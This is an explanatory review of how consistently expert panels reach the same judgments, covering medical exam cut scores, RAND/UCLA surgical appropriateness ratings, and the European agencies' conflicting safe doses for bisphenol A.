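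They rated the tests by the Angoff method and by a new method based on importance. Under the new method, judges gave each question a score from 1 to 3 for how much other knowledge depends on it, how often students will need it in the next stage of the course, and how serious it would be not to know it. The researchers rescaled the total to a percentage, and the average across questions became the cut score. These are the cut scores from the judges' private ratings, before the panels discussed the test in question:

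| Method and test | Panel of seven | Panel of eight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff, first test | 44.6 | 38.4 | 6.2 |
| Angoff, second test | 40.2 | 39.2 | 1.0 |
| Importance, first test | 58.8 | 46.1 | 12.7 |
| Importance, second test | 61.8 | 47.0 | 14.8 |

The same judges, looking at the same questions, disagreed much more about how important the material was than about how well weak students would do. Judges can be right or wrong about performance, and years of marking give them similar experience of it, while importance depends more on what each judge values.

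The evidence is weak, because the panels were so small that a couple of demanding judges could produce a gap this large, and it would appear on both tests. The judges also co-wrote the paper, which proposed the new method. Still, the result suggests that panels will find it harder to agree on what should count than on what will happen.

### When every school uses its own procedure

The Australian and British studies are natural comparisons, built on questions that the schools shared.

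Ward and colleagues compared the cut scores that nine Australian schools set for the same 49 multiple-choice questions, which were for students in the early, pre-clinical years. Four schools had a cut score of 50 per cent, one had 55 and four had 60. These appear to be the medians of each school's question ratings, which would make them coarser than ordinary Angoff averages. On average, two of these schools differ by 5.6 percentage points.

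The schools set similar cut scores but agreed less about individual questions. Correlations between pairs of schools ranged from −0.116 to 0.632. Among the five schools that used a modified Angoff method without requiring consensus, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.63, far below the 0.92 to 0.97 in Norcini and Shea's study. Only two of the ten schools in the survey showed their judges performance data.

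Ward and colleagues attribute the differences in cut scores to method because students at these schools perform about equally well. That similarity rules out the explanation that schools with better students demand more, but it does not separate the effect of the method from that of the panel. Only one of the nine schools used the Ebel method, and only one used the Nedelsky method, so an unusual result at either school could have come from the method or from the panel using it. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that the schools may expect different things of their students.

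The characteristics of individual judges explained little. Among 28 judges at four schools, those who knew the curriculum well had a median cut score of 55, against 60 for the rest. This difference was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.044) but not in another (p = 0.136). Clinicians and scientists did not differ significantly.

The British evidence covers more schools. Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues, in *Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools*, sent schools a common set of questions for their final examinations in two successive years. They compared standards at 19 schools in the first year and 26 in the second:

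| | 2013/14 | 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared questions | 55 | 60 |
| Schools compared | 19 | 26 |
| Lowest cut score | 52.0 | 48.1 |
| Distance from lowest to highest | 14.5 | 25.0 |
| Width of the middle half of schools | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The full range of cut scores exaggerates the disagreement, because it depends on the two most unusual schools and tends to grow as more schools join. The range of the middle half is a better guide. If the cut scores are roughly normally distributed, its width implies an average gap of about five points between two schools chosen at random, which is close to the Australian figure. In a survey before the study, the schools' assessment leads put the smallest educationally important difference between the strictest and most lenient schools at four points, so an average gap of five is still meaningful by their standard.

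Taylor and colleagues imagined a school with 200 students, 3 per cent of whom scored within each five-point band above the lowest cut score. If the school used the strictest standard instead of the most lenient, 18 more students would fail in the first year and 30 more in the second. The real effect would be smaller, because the shared questions made up only about a third of each examination, and students had other assessments to pass and chances to resit.

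Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference between schools that used the Angoff method and those that used the Ebel method. This weakens the case that method explains the gaps but doesn't rule it out, because each label covers many different procedures. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that variations within one method can matter more than the choice between methods. They did not ask schools how many judges they used or who the judges were.

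Schools that were strict in the first year tended to be strict in the second, with a correlation of 0.57 across the 18 schools that took part in both. Part of the gap between schools must therefore be stable, perhaps because the same judges returned or because each school has its own idea of a borderline student. Taylor and colleagues suggest that judges may be influenced by the students they see every day. If so, a second panel from the same school would be similarly strict, and two panels at one school would differ less than panels from different schools. With only 18 schools, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

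Gaps have been larger in practical examinations, where students move between stations and carry out a clinical task at each. Boursicot, Roberts and Pell compared the pass marks that five British medical schools set for the same stations. Taylor and colleagues cite this study and two others like it, and put the difference between the strictest and most lenient schools at around 20 per cent for a single station. One of the three studies found a gap without the Angoff method. It used a borderline method, in which examiners watch real students and the pass mark comes from the marks of those they consider borderline. The gap over a whole examination could be smaller, because each station is a small part of it and a school that is strict at one may be lenient at another.

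### Does discussion bring panels together?

*The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* explains that organisers add discussion and performance data to an Angoff session because they expect both to make it more reliable. The evidence for this comes mostly from single panels. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a panel rated two practice papers for the Korean nursing examination. On the first paper, the judges' initial ratings had a standard deviation above 20 points on 36 questions. By the second paper, after the panel had practised and talked, only three questions had a spread that wide. The researchers concluded that the method could produce stable results, but a second panel might have agreed just as closely on a different standard.

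Advice on panel size rests on the same assumption. Fowell and colleagues (2008), whose advice Ho and colleagues followed, recommend at least ten judges if they will not discuss their ratings and six if they will, because discussion reduces the variation between judges. Under this advice, discussion replaces four judges, but it cannot supply the views they would have added. The Malaysian panels met the recommended minimum and discussed their ratings, but still finished 16 points apart.

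Burr and colleagues provide a partial comparison of the panels. Each panel discussed only one of the two tests, so neither test has a cut score from both panels after discussion. Agreement among the judges rose in all four discussions. In the panel of seven, for example, the intraclass correlation for the Angoff ratings rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

The distance from the other panel's private ratings did not shrink in the same way. With the importance method, it grew from 12.7 to 19.5 points on the first test and from 14.8 to 16.6 on the second, because the stricter panel became stricter and the more lenient one more lenient. With the Angoff method, it fell from 6.2 to 4.2 points on the first test and rose from 1.0 to 1.3 on the second. The other panel might also have moved if it had discussed the same test, so these figures show only that a panel can become more united without moving closer to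 the other panel.

Tannenbaum and Kannan's panels were close to each other with or without discussion, so discussion does not always drive panels apart the way it seems to have among the grant reviewers Pier and colleagues studied. Performance data seem more likely to bring panels together, because every panel can receive the same figures, but the effect on the cut score may still be small. According to Ho and colleagues, when Novakovic (2008) gave judges performance data after they had discussed their ratings, their estimates followed the real difficulty of the questions more closely, but the final cut scores barely changed.

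At one of the two Australian schools where judges had to reach a consensus on every question, the panel rated 39 of the 49 questions at exactly 50 per cent, however hard they were. Ward and colleagues report that its ratings barely correlated with those of the other eight schools (between −0.001 and 0.168). Its cut score was still 50, the same as at three of those schools.

A second panel with the same habit would also set a cut score of about 50 in any year, whether the paper was easy or hard. The school would have excellent inter-panel reliability, but its cut score would hardly depend on the examination. Requiring a consensus does not have to lead to this, since ratings at the other consensus school correlated at 0.33 to 0.52 with those at the five ordinary Angoff schools.

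A direct test of the effect of discussion would compare two panels' cut scores on the same questions before and after they talked. Ho and colleagues collected the data for such a test in Malaysia, where both panels recorded ratings in all three rounds, but their article compares only the final round. The earlier ratings would show whether the panels were already 16 points apart before discussion began.

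## Do repeated medical panels sort the same cases the same way?

Repeated medical panels sort most cases the same way, but one panel can still judge twice as many of the operations actually performed to be unjustified as another does. The best evidence comes from the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s to find out whether some patients were having unnecessary operations while others missed operations they needed. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, the method differs from other expert panels in how much research there is on its reliability and validity.

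### From ratings to a verdict

Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient a surgeon sees, so the method uses expert judgement to fill the gaps. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how the organisers review the research and write a list of clinical scenarios, usually several hundred and sometimes more than 2,000. One scenario might be a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drugs, two diseased coronary arteries, a weakened heart and a low to moderate surgical risk.

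Each panellist rates every scenario from 1 to 9. A 1 means the procedure's expected harms greatly outweigh its benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. Panellists must ignore cost. They first rate the scenarios at home, then meet for a day or two to discuss those they disagree on, and then rate every scenario again individually. The moderator tries to clear up misunderstandings but does not push for consensus.

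A fixed rule turns the final ratings into one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Appropriate | 7 to 9, without disagreement |
| Uncertain | 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement |
| Inappropriate | 1 to 3, without disagreement |

On a panel of nine, "disagreement" usually means that at least three people gave a rating of 1 to 3 and at least three gave 7 to 9. Suppose the ratings are 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, but three people gave a rating of 3 or lower, so the verdict is "uncertain". If one of them changed a 3 to a 4, the verdict would be "appropriate".

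Some panels then rate the appropriate scenarios again for necessity. A procedure is necessary if not offering it would be improper and it has a reasonable chance of bringing the patient more than a small benefit. Researchers use the "inappropriate" ratings to measure overuse and the "necessary" ratings to measure underuse.

### Three panels from the same list

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the whole process three times each for hysterectomy and coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or by widening an artery. Specialist societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew three panels of nine for each procedure, picking at random within each specialty. Every heart panel had three cardiac surgeons, three cardiologists who perform procedures, one cardiologist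 who does not, and two primary care doctors (Shekelle 2008, *Appropriateness criteria*). The heart panels received the same research and scenarios but had separate moderators.

The table gives the share of scenarios on which each pair of panels agreed, and a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) for all three panels together:

| Question | Agreement by pair, per cent | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is revascularization inappropriate? | 95, 94, 96 | 0.52 |
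| Is revascularization necessary? | 93, 92, 92 | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 88, 70, 74 | 0.51 |

The two overuse kappas are almost identical, but pairs of panels disagreed on 5 per cent of the heart scenarios and 23 per cent of the hysterectomy scenarios. The heart kappa is low because the panels seldom called revascularization inappropriate. If they used that label equally often, these figures imply that each panel applied it to 5 or 6 scenarios in 100, and that a second panel would have confirmed only about half of those judgments. A second panel would have confirmed about nine in ten of the judgments that revascularization was necessary.

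One hysterectomy panel seems to account for most of the disagreement. When three panels split over a yes-or-no question, one is always alone. The pairwise figures imply that the hysterectomy panels split on 34 per cent of scenarios, and that this panel was alone on 22 per cent of all scenarios. A study with only two panels could have found 88 per cent agreement without this panel, or 70 per cent with it.

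Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are more reliable when they can extrapolate from solid research, and the research was much stronger for revascularization than for hysterectomy. They call this a conjecture that needs more study. It is plausible, but the trial compared only two procedures, and a single unusual panel could have produced much of the difference in reliability.

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had had the operations. The share of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent, so about twice as many operations would be inappropriate under the strictest panel's criteria as under the most lenient panel's. The share classified as necessary varied by 20 per cent. The researchers concluded that the criteria may help to compare populations but should not be used alone to direct an individual patient's care.

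Shekelle's later editorial is more favourable. He points out that doctors reading the same X-ray images of coronary arteries agree with a kappa of about 0.53, so the method is about as reliable at finding overuse as tests cardiologists rely on every day. The comparison is loose because kappa depends on how common each verdict is.

### Estimating the error rate

*Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method* (Shekelle et al., 2001) uses the three-panel design to estimate how often one panel misclassifies a case. Sensitivity is the share of truly inappropriate operations that a panel labels inappropriate. Specificity is the share of the other operations that it does not label inappropriate. For underuse, the same two measures apply to necessary operations that patients did not receive.

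| Use | Sensitivity, per cent | Specificity, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse of revascularization | 68 | 99 |
| Overuse of hysterectomy | 89 | 86 |
| Underuse of revascularization | 94 | 97 |

These errors distort the count of inappropriate operations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hysterectomies are truly inappropriate. A panel with these error rates would identify 89 of them but would also wrongly label 14 per cent of the other 900, or 126, as inappropriate. It would report 215 inappropriate operations, more than twice the real number. For 1,000 revascularizations with the same true rate, it would identify 68, wrongly label 9, and report 77. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the overuse of hysterectomy and underestimated that of revascularization.

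The researchers had no outside record of which operations were truly inappropriate, so they inferred the error rates statistically from the three panels' verdicts. If all three panels shared a mistaken belief about a treatment, the calculation would treat that belief as correct. The estimates therefore measure consistency between panels more than accuracy.

### Disagreement about the middle category

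Panels rarely give the same case opposite ratings. Washington and colleagues compared three panels that met in person with a fourth that worked entirely by mail. Agreement between the two methods (kappa) was 0.57 for overuse of revascularization, 0.70 for overuse of hysterectomy and 0.76 for underuse of revascularization. No revascularization case was rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate or necessary by the other. Three of the 636 hysterectomy cases were. Nearly all the disagreement about overuse must therefore have been between "inappropriate" and "uncertain".

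Reversals are rare partly because of the scoring rule. For a verdict to flip from "inappropriate" to "appropriate", a majority of one panel has to rate the procedure at 3 or below and a majority of the other at 7 or above, whereas a single vote can move a verdict into the middle category, "uncertain". The rule also classes a procedure as "uncertain" when a panel is split, so two panels can count as agreeing even when the members of each disagree sharply among themselves. The rarity of reversals does show that the majorities on two panels seldom hold opposite views, but it gives little information about how closely the panels agree.

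Borderline verdicts can easily change even within one panel. A Spanish panel on revascularization re-examined 90 of its roughly 2,000 scenarios because their verdicts seemed inconsistent with the rest. According to Fitch and colleagues, a small shift by one or two panellists would generally have changed the category in these cases.

Doctors may also find it easier to agree on who needs a heart procedure than on who should not have one. In the 1998 trial, kappa was 0.83 for necessary revascularization and 0.52 for inappropriate revascularization.

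A panel's mix of specialties also affects its ratings. Fitch and colleagues report that single-specialty panels generally rate more scenarios as appropriate than mixed panels do, and that the doctors on mixed panels who perform a procedure give it the highest ratings.

### From scenarios to patients

A list of scenarios gives every type of patient equal weight, however rare, so two panels can disagree about many scenarios but few patients, or the reverse. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared one panel made up only of ophthalmologists with two that mixed specialties, one of which met while the other worked by mail. All three rated 2,894 scenarios, with a weighted kappa of 0.53. When the researchers matched the charts of 1,020 patients to the scenarios, they needed only 259 of the scenarios.

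| Verdict, per cent | Ophthalmologists | Mixed, met | Mixed, by mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios: inappropriate | 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Patients: appropriate | 92 | 92 | 70 |
| Patients: uncertain | 8 | 7 | 26 |
| Patients: inappropriate | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The two mixed panels called similar numbers of scenarios inappropriate, while the ophthalmologists' number differed. For real patients, however, the ophthalmologists' results matched those of the mixed panel that met, and the postal panel's differed. The researchers warn that these two panels may have matched only because surgeons in the sample seldom operated on the kinds of patients the panels disagreed about.

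The postal panel may have reached many uncertain verdicts because it never met. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996) followed a Dutch panel through two rounds on 1,126 heart scenarios. Most verdicts stayed the same, but a significant number moved from equivocal to definite, so a panel that never meets might leave more cases uncertain. Washington and colleagues' overuse figures would not show this, because they combine "uncertain" and "appropriate" as "not inappropriate". Their results support using postal panels to look for overuse, but not to estimate how many operations are clearly justified. However, the two mixed cataract panels also had different members, so the lack of a meeting may not be the cause.

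In practice, panels have little room to disagree about bypass surgery. *The Appropriateness of Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery in Academic Medical Centers* (1996) reports that 83 per cent of operations at 12 hospitals were necessary, another 9 per cent appropriate, 7 per cent uncertain and 1.6 per cent inappropriate. A panel that doubled the inappropriate share would change the verdict on only 16 patients in 1,000. Panels have more room to disagree about angioplasty, which widens an artery with a balloon. Scrip's *NEW YORK PTCA STUDY*, a trade-press report, describes two studies that used the same method in the same New York hospitals and found that nearly 91 per cent of bypass operations were appropriate, but only 58 per cent of angioplasties.

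In a British study that Shekelle describes in his editorial, Hemingway and colleagues had two panels write separate criteria for coronary angiography, the X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Agreement between the panels, measured by kappa, was 0.58. The researchers then applied the criteria to 9,356 patients with recent chest pain. Of the patients who should have had the test, 57 per cent had missed it by one panel's criteria and 71 per cent by the other's. Under either panel's criteria, patients who missed an appropriate test went on to have more heart attacks and other serious heart trouble, so both panels were identifying patients at real risk even though they set different thresholds.

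### What random sampling adds

Most of the examination studies drew their judges from a single institution, and organisers often matched the panels by hand. Shekelle and colleagues drew theirs at random from a defined list of experts, so the differences among their panels show what would happen if a health service convened another panel from the same list. They also had three panels for each procedure, while most examination studies had two. The heart panels had separate moderators, so a moderator's influence could show up as disagreement.

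Panels are usually chosen less carefully. The organisers of a recent panel on heart failure, for example, found their 16 experts through international meetings and publications (*The management of heart failure cardiogenic shock*). Nobody can say what population such a panel represents, or how much a second panel might differ. Random sampling does not remove every shared influence, though. The specialist societies decided who was on the list, and an error in the research summary would have misled all three panels.

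Fitch and colleagues describe software that uses one panel's ratings to estimate the chance that a second panel would also find a treatment appropriate. For surgery on one type of patient with an enlarged prostate, the estimate was 96 per cent. The calculation smooths out random noise between scenarios, but it cannot account for differences between panels because it uses ratings from only one.

There is also less research on repeated panels than there appears to be. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 37 studies of the method and reported inter-panel kappas from 0.52 to 0.83 for bypass surgery and hysterectomy, almost exactly the range from the 1998 trial alone. Test-retest kappas ran from 0.64 to 0.81, so some of the disagreement between panels would probably appear even if the same experts rated the cases twice.

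A panel that sets a hazard limit has a harder task than a medical panel. Medical panellists weigh a benefit and a risk to the same patient on a nine-point scale, and the organisers fix in advance which ratings count as appropriate. Estimates of a safe dose aren't confined to a scale, and two panels' figures can differ by a factor of a thousand. Medical panels can also call a case uncertain and leave it to the doctor, but a regulator has to publish one number, even if half the experts on a chemical favour a limit of 1 microgram and the other half favour 10.

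## Why do agencies set different limits for the same chemical?

Setting a safe dose involves a series of choices, and the differences between two agencies' choices multiply. In 2023, two European agencies published safe doses that differed by a factor of a thousand for bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and food-can linings. Both agencies could read the same studies and wanted to protect the general public over a lifetime. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over whether a change in the immune cells of healthy mice counts as harm.

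### From an animal study to a safe dose

Toxicologists usually start from animal experiments because they can't give people a suspect chemical to find out what dose harms them. They first decide which studies are sound enough to use. Then they look for the critical effect, the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose, because a limit that prevents it should prevent the others too.

Agencies use the critical effect to set a point of departure. They can use the highest dose at which researchers saw no harm, but that depends on which doses the researchers tested. If researchers gave rats 50, 500 and 1,000 micrograms and saw damage from 500 upwards, the point of departure is 50, although the damage might begin at 60 or at 450. Agencies can instead use a benchmark dose. Analysts fit a curve to the results, find the dose at which the effect reaches a chosen size, such as a 10 per cent change,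 and take the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose. This uses more of the data, but somebody has to choose the size of the effect.

Animals and people process chemicals at different speeds, so the next step is to convert the animal dose into a human one. If the same dose leaves ten times as much of a chemical in a person's blood as in a mouse's, a person reaches the same blood level at a tenth of the mouse's dose, so the conversion factor is 0.1.

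Finally, the agency divides the dose by uncertainty factors. The traditional total is 100, which is a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the test animals, multiplied by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. An agency that has already converted the dose using blood measurements reduces the first factor. An agency may also add a factor if the research has gaps.

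Suppose two agencies read the same literature on an invented chemical. Agencies state these doses per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Step | Agency A | Agency B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of departure, micrograms | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Conversion factor | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Total uncertainty factor | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Safe dose, micrograms | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 |

The agencies' choices differ by at most a factor of three at each step, but their safe doses differ by a factor of twelve because B made the more cautious choice every time. If B had divided by 25 instead of 100, its safe dose would have been 0.2, and the two safe doses would have differed by a factor of three. Agencies can therefore disagree at every step and still publish similar limits.

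### How unusual is a large gap?

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, keeps a register of its disagreements with other bodies. The first four entries in EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018) date from 2006 to 2014. EFSA lists three as solved. These concerned tallow, the contaminant perchlorate, and two toxins that moulds produce in grain. The fourth, a dispute with the French agency ANSES over bisphenol A, is labelled "confirmed".

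The register is a poor guide to how often agencies disagree or by how much. It doesn't record the size of the gap, and it leaves out every chemical on which agencies agreed without an argument. The 2018 edition also predates the larger disputes over bisphenol A. An entry can also record a disagreement that doesn't involve two competing limits. According to FoodBev, a trade news site, EFSA said it differed from ANSES because the French agency had only identified hazards, while EFSA had carried out a full risk assessment.

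Comparing only final limits also misses disagreements that agencies resolved earlier. The perchlorate dispute arose over a draft and ended in a joint report, so such a comparison would count it as agreement.

Finding the typical ratio between agencies' limits would require comparing many chemicals, including uncontroversial ones. Bisphenol A alone isn't enough, because it is famous for how far apart its limits are. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (2024), Leist, Buettner and colleagues, writing for a food safety commission of the German Research Foundation, call such contradictory cases generally rare but don't count them. They also report that most regulators worldwide accepted EFSA's first safe dose for bisphenol A, from 2006. Some of those regulators may have adopted the figure without deriving their own.

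### Bisphenol A since 2006

The safe doses that Leist and colleagues list for bisphenol A fall into two groups. A nanogram is a thousandth of a microgram.

| Year | Agency | Safe dose, nanograms | Critical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50,000 | Lower body and organ weights in rodents |
| 2015 | EFSA, temporary | 4,000 | Changed kidney weight in mice |
| 2021 | EFSA, draft | 0.04 | More Th17 immune cells in mice |
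| 2023 | EFSA, final | 0.2 | More Th17 immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | BfR, Germany | 200 | Lower sperm count in rats |

BfR is Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. Leist and colleagues put the full range of limits at 250,000-fold, excluding the 2021 draft. Including the draft widens the range to 1.25 million-fold.

Britain's Committee on Toxicity gives the steps behind each figure in its *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026). In 2015, EFSA started with a benchmark dose of 8,960 micrograms for a change in the kidney weight of mice. It multiplied this by a conversion factor of 0.068 to get a human dose of 609 micrograms. It then divided by 150 to get a limit of about 4 micrograms. The 150 is the product of 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 6 for gaps in the research.

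In 2023, EFSA started from 0.53 micrograms, about 17,000 times less than in 2015. Its conversion factor was about four times lower, and its total uncertainty factor was 50, a third of the earlier one. The new critical effect therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall in the limit from 2015 to 2023, since the smaller uncertainty factor alone would have raised the limit.

Regulators use these figures to set legal limits. BfR's *Bisphenol A in Everyday Products* (2021) explains that the European Commission used the 2015 safe dose to limit how much bisphenol A could pass from packaging into food, and allowed packaging to contribute at most a fifth of that dose. For a 60-kilogram person, a fifth of the safe dose is 48 micrograms a day. If that person eats a kilogram of packaged food a day, this works out to 48 micrograms per kilogram of food, close to the legal limit of 50.

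EFSA estimated in 2015 that European adults took in 100 to 400 nanograms of bisphenol A per kilogram of body weight per day from food, and children up to 900. These intakes were all below EFSA's 2015 safe dose but are far above its 2023 limit of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram. BfR's limit is 200. An adult who takes in 150 nanograms per kilogram a day is therefore within BfR's limit but at 750 times EFSA's, while one who takes in 300 exceeds both.

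EFSA concluded that bisphenol A in food was a health concern. Germany's BfR declined to judge the risk until it had newer exposure data, because the existing estimates are based mainly on measurements from 2008 to 2012 and intake has probably fallen since.

### Does a change in immune cells count as harm?

Th17 cells are white blood cells that help the body fight fungal infections and take part in inflammation. In the experiment behind EFSA's limit, Luo and colleagues gave pregnant mice bisphenol A in their drinking water until the pups were three weeks old. According to Leist and colleagues, the share of Th17 cells in the spleens of female pups rose from about 1.2 per cent without bisphenol A to 2.1 per cent at the middle dose and 3.2 per cent at the highest. EFSA set its benchmark at a 40 per cent increase, based on the natural variation in healthy people.

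The pups had more Th17 cells but were not ill. This increase is an intermediate effect, a change that might lead to a disease such as inflammation or infertility. The agencies disagree about when an intermediate effect is enough to set a limit.

EFSA defended its choice in a joint report with the European Medicines Agency, EMA (2023). It uses the World Health Organization's definition of an adverse effect, which does not require the effect to end in disease. In people, Th17 cells and the molecules they release are involved in psoriasis, multiple sclerosis and one form of asthma, and drugs that block this pathway have worked against chronic inflammation of the body's linings. Later mouse studies also found more Th17 cells at similar doses. EFSA agreed that nobody had shown a direct causal link between Th17 cells and the kind of allergy under discussion, but argued that the evidence as a whole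 can establish a link between an early change and disease even if no single study traces every step.

The European Medicines Agency accepted that the cells had increased but wanted direct evidence that the increase causes illness. It also questioned whether such low doses could matter, because Europeans' urine contains far more bisphenol A than people would excrete at EFSA's new limit. That argument is weaker, because it shows only that most people exceed the limit, not that doing so is harmless.

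BfR says it is unclear whether extra Th17 cells cause diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis or merely accompany them, and that drugs against these cells have failed in several of those diseases. EFSA's claim about the body's linings could still be true, since a pathway can drive one disease and not another. BfR also cites a large American programme in which researchers gave rats bisphenol A from the womb to the age of two and found no harmful effects in more than 530 immune tests, even at 25 million nanograms a day.

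EFSA answered that the programme never measured Th17 cells in mice. The rat results are good evidence that bisphenol A does not cause obvious immune disease in rats, but they can't settle whether extra Th17 cells lead to disease unless the rats had extra Th17 cells.

Leist and colleagues suggest repeating the mouse experiment with higher doses to see whether Th17 cells keep rising and whether the animals develop inflammation. They want agencies to be able to commission such studies when the evidence is contradictory. Most European regulators only evaluate research done by others.

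Even if EFSA had dropped the Th17 result, its limit might not have been close to BfR's. The second most sensitive effect EFSA identified was a loss of egg-producing follicles in the ovaries of mice. The European Medicines Agency rejected that evidence too, objecting that it came from a single study that reported only ratios, and that a lower follicle count does not establish reduced fertility.

### Which studies to trust

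EFSA set its study-selection rules in advance and consulted the public on them. For most effects, its panel considered new research published between January 2013 and 15 October 2018, with a few later exceptions (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*). Fixed rules make it harder for experts to pick the studies that suit them, but BfR and the Committee on Toxicity objected that these rules left out relevant work.

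The agencies disagreed mainly over which results to trust. Publication dates don't explain why they started from different studies, since Luo and colleagues published their mouse experiment in 2016, between the two rat studies behind BfR's limit, which appeared in 2013 and 2018.

BfR considers the mouse experiment unsuitable for calculating a dose. The researchers kept the mice in cages of polycarbonate, a plastic made from bisphenol A, and did not test the feed for the chemical, so the animals may have taken in more than the recorded dose. Leist and colleagues add that standard rodent feed usually contains soy compounds that act like oestrogen and may affect Th17 cells. They also say that the raw data are not available.

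Other scientists object more to the studies that agencies relied on before. *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies* (2024) criticises EFSA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for relying on industry-funded studies in earlier assessments. Companies ran these studies under good laboratory practice, a set of rules for conducting and recording experiments. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) on Bisphenol A Regulation* welcomes EFSA's decision to consider academic studies as well. Academic studies may measure effects that the standard tests miss, but they do not have to meet the same requirements for procedure and records.

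BfR's own point of departure can be challenged as too low. Some studies it reviewed reported damage to male reproduction from about 100 micrograms, while comparable ones found none at 450,000. BfR relied on the positive results as a precaution. In 2024 the FDA reviewed four studies of sperm and testes, including the two BfR had relied on. It considered the two that found no harm stronger than the two that did, and kept its existing point of departure of 5,000 micrograms, at least 100 times higher than either of BfR's. The Committee on Toxicity called the FDA's review clear and scientifically robust but sided with BfR, and attributed the difference to how each body weighed the evidence.

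### Converting a mouse's dose to a human's

EFSA's conversion factor for mice was 0.0155, which means a person would need only about a 65th of a mouse's dose to have the same amount of bisphenol A in the blood over time. BfR's median factor was 0.56, or slightly more than half the mouse's dose. Both agencies used the same two human studies, so the difference comes mainly from the mouse data.

EFSA kept the mouse data from its 2015 assessment but adopted new human data, which showed about four times as much exposure for a given dose as it had previously assumed. BfR objects that the mouse study measured only one or two animals at each time point and tracked blood levels for one hour. It preferred two other studies that used more animals and covered 24 hours. Both date from 2011, before EFSA's publication window began, so the selection rules may have influenced the conversion more than the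 choice of critical effect.

BfR estimates that EFSA's choice of mouse data alone makes the safe dose 10 to 100 times too low. The published conversion factors support this estimate. BfR's *Bisphenol A* (2023) gives a range of 0.19 to 1.56 for mice, which is 12 to 101 times EFSA's factor. BfR's criticism seems convincing here, because a few measurements over one hour can't show how long a chemical stays in the blood. But correcting the conversion would not close the gap, since BfR's median factor would raise EFSA's safe dose to only about 6 nanograms, some 34 times below BfR's.

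### Two ways to allow for uncertainty

EFSA used a single number at each step. It divided its human dose of 8.2 nanograms by 2.5 for remaining differences between species and by 10 for differences among people. It then divided by a further 2 because its panel had estimated a 57 to 73 per cent probability that some other effect of bisphenol A began at a lower dose than the Th17 effect. Dividing by the combined factor of 50 gives 0.16 nanograms, which EFSA rounded to 0.2.

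BfR combined a range of possible conversion factors with ranges for other unknowns, such as how much people differ and the effect of dosing the animals for longer. For one rat study, the resulting safe dose was between 0.14 and 39 micrograms. For the other, it was between 0.20 and 78. BfR averaged the two lower ends to get 0.17 and rounded this to 0.2 micrograms, which it regards as protecting 99 per cent of the population with 95 per cent confidence.

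The evidence left BfR a wide range of possible limits. Each of its intervals spans a factor of several hundred, and the agency had to choose a point within it. If the intervals are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, their midpoints are about 2 and 4 micrograms, near EFSA's 2015 safe dose. BfR used the lower ends, so its limit is 10 to 20 times stricter than a middle estimate would have been.

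Neither approach covers every kind of uncertainty. BfR's calculation starts from reduced sperm count, so its 95 per cent confidence does not account for the chance that EFSA is right about the immune system. BfR separately checked that its limit would prevent a doubling of the immune changes it could model, but EFSA's benchmark for Th17 cells was an increase of only 40 per cent.

### What happens when agencies cannot agree?

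Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002, the European Union's general food law, requires EFSA to watch for differences between its opinions and those of bodies with similar tasks. When EFSA finds one, it must contact the other body so that both have the relevant information and can identify what they disagree about. If the dispute is substantive and the other party is an EU agency or a national body in a member state, the two must resolve it or publish a joint document explaining the contested scientific issues and the uncertainties in the data. EFSA's *Advisory Forum Recommended Good Practice* gives guidance on disputes with national bodies.

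EFSA had to write two documents about its disagreements with other agencies over bisphenol A. The European Medicines Agency and BfR had both objected to EFSA's 2021 draft during the public consultation. Experts from EFSA and the medicines agency met in November 2022 but failed to agree. In their joint report, the two agencies said that convergence is impossible because they have different purposes, methods and definitions of harm.

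Those different purposes make the comparison with the medicines agency a less useful test of whether experts agree. The agency assesses packaging and equipment for medicines, where the patient also stands to benefit, and companies applying for approval have to submit standardised studies. EFSA had to protect the whole population using whatever research existed. BfR and EFSA had much more similar tasks, so the thousandfold gap between their limits is better evidence that a second group of experts can reach a different limit when it chooses its own method.

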